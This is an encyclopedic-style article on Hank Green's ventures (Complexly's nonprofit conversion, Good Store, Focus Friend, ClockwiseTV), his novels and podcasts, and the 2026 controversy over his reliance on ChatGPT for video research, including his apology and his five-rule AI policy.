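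In early 2026 Complexly became a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and Hank and John gave up all their equity. Hank joined the board and John became founder emeritus. Julie Walsh Smith remained chief executive, and the staff of about 80 kept their jobs. Complexly committed $8.5 million to new programming, nearly twice its philanthropic income for the previous year, but wouldn't say what most of it was for. Smith mentioned only a planned series about the specimens that zoos and museums don't display, and the company was still raising money for it.

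Green's main reason for making Complexly a nonprofit was that it would have better incentives. He told *Decoder* that an ordinary company with Crash Course's position in American schools would start charging for some of it or sell itself to an educational technology firm. The brothers had always promised to keep the videos free, but a promise from two owners lasts only as long as they own the company and don't change their minds. They met some potential buyers, who lost interest when they learned they couldn't put old or new videos behind a paywall. The brothers also considered employee ownership. But grant-makers that normally gave only to nonprofits were already giving to Complexly, and they indicated they would give more if it became one.

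Green also said he could have sold Complexly "for a lot of money", which doesn't quite fit with his account of the buyers. Presumably the company was worth a lot to a buyer who could charge for the videos and much less to one who couldn't. If so, the brothers had given up part of its value years earlier, when they promised to keep the videos free, and turning the company into a nonprofit made that promise very hard to break. Green told YouTube that an app was a "two-way door", since he could always withdraw it, but that turning a business into a nonprofit was a "one-way door".

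The legal work took about a year. The brothers had to find lawyers who could arrange the transfer without making the US tax authorities suspect tax evasion, and at one point they feared that giving the company away would leave them with a large bill. Employees also lost a possible payout, because Complexly, which shares its profits with staff, had promised them a similar share of the proceeds of any sale. Green said not many of them had been counting on one.

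Because gifts to Complexly are now tax-deductible, someone who pays tax at 30% gives up $35,000 of after-tax income by donating $50,000. Green said openly that he wanted this money, and complained that wealthy people told him they didn't know how best to use theirs while it sat in the bank "doing zilch". Despite the interview's title, he said most of the donors he had in mind were worth about $10 million.

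Green has named one danger of relying on donors. A nonprofit can please its funders with worthy videos that hardly anyone sees, whereas a company funded by advertising has to make videos people will watch. He wants the board to guard against this by checking whether Complexly is reaching more people. At the time of the interview, the board had only three members: Green, Complexly's co-founder; Smith, its chief executive; and Logan Smalley, the creator of the educational channel TED-Ed and an old friend of the brothers. Green planned to expand it to five or seven.

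Funders can also influence which subjects get covered. An institution that pays for a Crash Course series in effect decides that Complexly will make that series before another one. Small monthly donations are more flexible, because the studio can spend them on whatever it thinks best. YouTube's position is more awkward, because it is one of the nonprofit's main supporters and nearly all the nonprofit's viewers watch there. Green called himself "the most biased person you can talk to about YouTube", but he has criticised the company, including for training AI on creators' videos without clearly telling them. He said that this time he heard almost nothing back.

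Grants end, and Crash Course was in financial trouble in 2013 because it had depended on one large funder. It now has several large funders and thousands of small ones, and would probably survive losing any one of them. A recession that hit foundations, universities and patrons together would be harder to withstand.

### Good Store, Focus Friend and ClockwiseTV

Green has continued to start businesses outside Complexly. Good Store, which he runs with John, sells everyday goods and gives all its profits after tax to charity. It began in November 2020 as a monthly sock subscription and added coffee in 2022 and soap in 2023. By August 2022 the sock club had over 40,000 subscribers and the coffee club over 10,000. The two clubs donated $583,911 in the first quarter of 2023, or about $4 a month per subscriber if membership hadn't changed.

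Good Store had given away more than $10 million by August 2025. Newsday reports $17 million in grants made from the shop's profits through the brothers' foundation. The foundation also distributes money from the Project for Awesome, so the two totals may not cover the same donations. The shop raises money from much the same audience as the Project for Awesome, but it does so all year and by selling socks.

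In July 2025, Green and the developer Honey B Games released Focus Friend, an app for people who want to spend less time on their phones. The user sets a timer, which blocks other apps while a cartoon bean knits. Finishing a session earns points for decorating the bean's home. The app reached first place among free apps in Apple's App Store that August, and Google Play named it app of the year. But a free app can rank high in downloads without earning much, and Green hasn't presented Focus Friend as a way to pay for his videos.

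ClockwiseTV, a paid video app for children aged 8 to 12, has a similar purpose. Green told *Decoder* that this age group was a "no man's land" for funding, because grant-makers preferred younger children and older children chose their own videos. Parent and child agree on a stopping time, the app offers only videos that will finish before then, and it closes when the time is up. It has no advertising or autoplay, and a person checks every video before it is added to the app. Leslie Morgan is the chief executive.

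The app launched in two stages, so accounts of its launch date differ. In August 2026 it was in early access on tablets, at $39.99 for the first year, and Schilling reported in The Toy Insider that the full launch would come in November. The app now also works on phones but is available only in the United States. According to ClockwiseTV's *Screen Time App for Kids Ages 8-12*, a subscription costs $8.99 a month or $89.99 a year, after a launch offer of $6.99 or $69.99 that ran until 30 November.

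Many of the videos are re-edited from ones that creators, including Complexly, had already made. Complexly has promised to keep its own work free, so parents are paying mainly for the selection and the time limit. Tubefilter's *Hank Green says he wants to "put families back in control"* found it unclear whether the creators would receive any of the revenue. It is odd that Green left this unclear after his campaign over TikTok's payments. The question matters particularly for Complexly, a nonprofit, because Green sits on its board and also founded the company charging for the videos it supplies.

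## Novels, podcasts and his own videos

Green has also made work under his own name, including two novels, several podcasts, a comedy special and many short videos. Much of it relies on his audience's sense that they know him. In July 2026, a single phrase led many of them to ask how much of what he told them came from ChatGPT.

### Fiction about life online

Green's first success in fiction was *The Lizzie Bennet Diaries*, a web series he created with the writer and director Bernie Su. It retold Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* as the vlog of a graduate student who lives with her parents. The series ran for 100 main episodes from April 2012 to March 2013, and viewers could follow the characters on social media between episodes. It won an Emmy in 2013 for interactive programming. The vlog format suits the novel well because Lizzie complains about Darcy to the camera for months before he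 appears, so viewers pick up her prejudice first.

Green's first novel, *An Absolutely Remarkable Thing*, came out on 25 September 2018. He had begun it around 2013 as a graphic novel, and wrote about 40,000 words of it in 2015 during National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to draft a novel in November. The narrator, April May, comes across a large robot sculpture in Manhattan and makes a video about it with her friend Andy. She is famous by the next day, because 64 of these statues, which people call Carls, have appeared in cities around the world. People everywhere then start having the same dream, full of puzzles that no one person knows enough to solve.

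April becomes the Carls' best-known supporter. Her main opponent is Peter Petrawicki, who wrote a short bestseller calling the Carls invaders. Near the end, she receives a false clue with instructions to come alone to an address that turns out to be an empty warehouse. She goes, against a friend's advice, because she wants to get there before Petrawicki's side does, and livestreams herself as the building burns. Viewers notice that someone has changed the lyrics of a song playing in the warehouse. April works out what the new lyrics mean and asks her audience to touch gold to every Carl at once, which solves the puzzle.

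Fame nearly kills April, but the crowd it brings does something she couldn't have done alone. Green was more negative about fame in *The Verge*'s interview *Why Hank Green had to write a novel* (2018), where he called seeking it "a process of seeking dehumanization". He thought creators had a responsibility to their audiences, though each could meet it differently, and said he often couldn't stand those who ignored it.

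The novel debuted at number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. John had promoted it with billboards near Orlando and made it the training-kit sponsor of AFC Wimbledon, the English football club he supports. A bestseller list counts a single week's sales, which favours authors whose readers are ready to buy on the first day, so the ranking is better evidence of the brothers' audience than of the book's quality. Reviews were mixed. Lincee Ray of the Associated Press called the book a "thrilling journey" and liked its hard look at fame, and Alexis Gunderson of *Paste* found it "deeply human". *Entertainment Weekly* gave it a C and complained of "dialogue that verges on ghastly".

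The sequel, *A Beautifully Foolish Endeavor*, followed in July 2020. April's friends share the narration with her. Petrawicki now runs a company that sells access to an absorbing virtual world, and the danger shifts from April's enjoyment of her fame to the possibility that one company might control where everybody spends their time.

### Podcasts, short videos and stand-up

On *Dear Hank & John*, which began in 2015, the brothers answer listeners' questions with what they call dubious advice, then give the week's news from Mars (Hank's interest) and AFC Wimbledon (John's). *SciShow Tangents* is a panel game in which Green and his colleagues compete to amuse one another with scientific facts. On *Delete This*, he and his wife Katherine go through his social media posts and discuss whether he should have written them.

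Green uses TikTok to respond quickly to questions, news and complaints, as he did after the knitting video. Cobb (2026) reports in *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time* that his personal YouTube channel, hankschannel, had 3.2 million subscribers in August 2026. He posts there about whatever interests him, often science that would also have suited SciShow.

*Pissing Out Cancer* (2024) is a stand-up special about his lymphoma and its treatment, which he made for the comedy streaming service Dropout. Many of the jokes depend on knowing what the disease and the chemotherapy did to his body, so he explains a fair amount of biology.

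### What he has said about AI

Green had criticised AI companies many times before the dispute over his own use of their products. In autumn 2025, after OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2, he scrolled through a TikTok feed of its output, which included clips of Martin Luther King Jr. using Gen Z slang. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* reported the rant that followed. Green said OpenAI had "launched a lawsuit magnet into the world" by making it so easy to fake videos of real people. He pointed out that ChatGPT had begun generating feeds for users to scroll through unprompted, which he took as preparation for selling advertisements. He said that if this was OpenAI's business, "then it's nothing", because the plan had been to do the jobs of 40% of workers at a fraction of the cost. By March 2026 OpenAI was closing the Sora app.

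He has also taken seriously the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 he interviewed Nate Soares for about an hour about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He also presented a SciShow video, "We've Lost Control of AI", with funding from ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the video had 1.8 million views, more than 200 times what all the videos on ControlAI's own channel received in 2025 and early 2026.

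*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), published on fromjason.xyz, attacked the SciShow video at length, arguing that talk of extinction helps large AI companies by distracting from the harm they already do and encouraging rules that would shut out open-source competitors. It also noted that Green had read out a well-known one-sentence statement on AI risk but left out the word "extinction". It wrongly claimed that Nobel laureates had signed a different document; Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed this one. The objection about money is harder to answer, because ControlAI paid for a video that argued ControlAI's own case and ended with Green recommending the group, whereas a company that buys an advertisement in the middle of a science video usually has no stake in the science.

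In August 2026, in the middle of the dispute, Green called himself "not a pure AI-hater". He was disturbed by how companies had trained their models and worried about the climate and how fast those companies were gathering economic power. But he didn't think the technology should never have existed, and he believed that people in the industry took his criticism more seriously for that reason. Many of his fans considered this fence-sitting, according to *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There* (Donaldson, 2026).

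### "I appreciate the pushback"

On 22 July 2026, Green posted "You Have Never Seen a Normal Star" on his personal channel. The first complaint was about a graphic showing how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. Plagiarism Today judged the graphic to be clearly AI-generated, and its numbers were wrong. Green apologized, explained that he had found it online while in a rush, and cut that part of the video.

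A week later, Complexly released an episode of Ask Hank Anything about human language, with the creator SoupyTime as the guest. At one point, the episode cuts to "future Hank", who amends an earlier answer. "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback," he begins, is that a word is a human invention, made by bodies and brains working together. *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026) explains that chatbots often use the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" when a user corrects them. Many viewers concluded that Green had argued with ChatGPT about his script and then read its reply aloud.

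Green replied on X that he hadn't been reading AI-generated text. He said the phrase was unscripted and that he had meant it for SoupyTime. But he agreed that the video had an "AI feel" and admitted to "relying too much on generated notes". He called this a bad habit at a time when he had taken on too much. The reply satisfied few people, and he deleted it.

By 1 August he had written a much longer apology on the Nerdfighters' Reddit forum. He said he was "mortified" and had "been relying too heavily on AI as a research aid". ChatGPT quickly found him papers he hadn't known existed, but he thought it had kept him from finding his own way into a subject. He also wrote that he got "dopamine" from using LLMs and from doing more and more, which he now considered unhealthy. Katherine and John had both told him something similar.

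In his interview with YouTube the same year, Green had compared the freedom of running an old channel to that of old men who don't mind farting in public. If people thought less of the brothers because they had messed up, he said, "what do I care?" But on Reddit he wrote that he was most scared of "ruining myself for people". In the interview he had meant jokes and experiments that might fail, which viewers can forgive without changing their minds about him, whereas this mistake made some of them doubt that they had been hearing from him at all.

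Reports differ on how much he paused. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, he planned to stop posting on hankschannel and to suspend his two online puzzle games, SMUSH and 4×3. Pearl reported that only the games would stop and that the channel would have fewer videos. It is unclear whether the games have returned or the channel has gone back to its old pace. Vlogbrothers carried on, and on 7 August Green used it to announce an AI policy for his own work. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, lists its five rules, which amount to the following:

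1. No LLM will write, edit or outline any part of a script.
2. A person will always come up with the thesis of a video.
3. Videos will have no AI-generated images or music, and Green will do his best to remove any that slip in.
4. He will never trust what an LLM produces as a source.
5. Educational videos will link to primary sources in their descriptions.

The third rule would have covered the star graphic, but none of the five forbids using ChatGPT to find papers, which Green had apologized for. The ban on outlines may rule out some of his "generated notes", but he would have to decide when notes become an outline, since a summary of five papers in a sensible order is already close to one. Viewers can check whether a video links to its sources, but they have to take his word on who wrote the script.

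Complexly has had an AI policy since 2023. Before the dispute, Green told Digiday in *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos* that any words by ChatGPT in a script would be "a failure of the policy". If the phrase really was unscripted, he had kept to that standard. His new rules go further by also covering editing and outlines.

### Whether AI wrote any of the script

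Several accounts state as fact that AI contributed to the script. Chris Hall, a researcher, says in the UTS article that Green accidentally read out AI phrasing left in a script and later admitted relying on AI for script writing. *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises After Admitting His ChatGPT Use* (Kanchwala, 2026) also refers to "an AI-assisted script". Neither quotes Green admitting this. In statements quoted in other reports, he admits using AI for research and notes but denies the rest.

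Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* instead states that a chatbot didn't write the line, but this also relies on Green's word. Plagiarism Today was more careful, saying that the phrase is typical of AI writing but can't prove anything by itself.

Green's explanation is plausible, since someone returning to a point that a guest has challenged might well thank the guest. But his apology weakens his denial a little. He wrote that he had been moving so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me", and that he didn't *think* his words had ever been anyone else's. Someone who works from generated notes could repeat a phrase from them without noticing.

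He might also have picked up the habit from months of talking to a chatbot. Daphne Ippolito, who researches language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely heavily on AI for writing start to communicate like it, even when they are saying what they mean. Alex Shultz, writing in Hard Reset, thought this would be "probably worse" than a lie. That seems harsh, since people pick up phrases from whatever they read and hear all day. The phrase doesn't show whether the ideas came from ChatGPT, which matters much more.

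### The argument over research

Scientific American's reporters found other science communicators using AI much as Green does. Joe Hanson, who presents *Be Smart* on PBS, has used it to "wade through the complexity" of his topics. Kanta Dihal of Imperial College London said that people can hardly keep up with the volume of new research without help. The molecular biologist Raven Baxter uses AI for coding and for learning about her audience, but asks other scientists about subjects outside her field.

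Baxter's method has an advantage over searching for papers, because a specialist can tell her that everyone in the field ignores a certain result, or that she has asked the wrong question. Even if a chatbot finds the right papers, it may influence which ones a presenter reads first and what seems important about them. Links in the description would let viewers check the facts Green chose, but wouldn't show them what he never came across. Green made much the same complaint about losing his way "into and around a topic".

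Green's harshest critics worried more about trust than accuracy. Donaldson argued that viewers would now wonder whether every slip in the past two years of videos was a ChatGPT error. Some viewers had already gone back to the knitting video and asked whether AI had written it. Green denied that it had. One fan told the Nerdfighter forum that the community would never accept AI, whether or not it had valid uses. Plagiarism Today, whose writer is a longtime fan, noted uneasily that overwork is also the excuse plagiarists give, though he didn't consider Green's conduct as serious as plagiarism.

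Lindsay (2026), in *Hank Green's problem is not with AI*, thought that overwork was Green's whole problem. She argued that headlines about addiction had misread his apology, because the "dopamine" came from doing more and more as well as from the chatbot. Green had also described rushing out small video ideas to get to "the more important stuff". Her reading fits Green, whose fans count the days since he last started something new. It explains why he leaned on ChatGPT, but viewers who object to using AI for research would object just as much even if he had not been overworked.

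Others defended the use itself. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* called the reaction to AI in creative work a "purity test" that treats a chatbot used to guide someone's thinking the same as one that produces the whole work. It cited the journalist Matthew Zeitlin's point that Green was getting the productivity gains that AI companies promise. He was, but his critics didn't want more videos from him. Vlogbrothers viewers had stayed with a channel that openly declined to chase views, and many of them watched to see Green work something out for himself.

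Disclosure might have prevented some of the anger. Trusting News' *Creator's AI controversy is a reminder to talk openly* reported that 94% of people in its research wanted journalists to say when they use AI, and argued that a policy on a website isn't enough if the audience never sees it. The finding is about journalists, and some Nerdfighters would have objected however early Green told them. But they wouldn't also have had to wonder what else he had left out. His five rules still don't require him to say when ChatGPT has helped research a particular video.

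The dispute doesn't seem to have driven away many viewers, since vlogbrothers still had over four million subscribers that autumn. Subscriber counts are a poor measure of trust, though, because people who lose interest often don't unsubscribe. The next Project for Awesome, due in February 2027, should be a better test, because it raises money from the same viewers.
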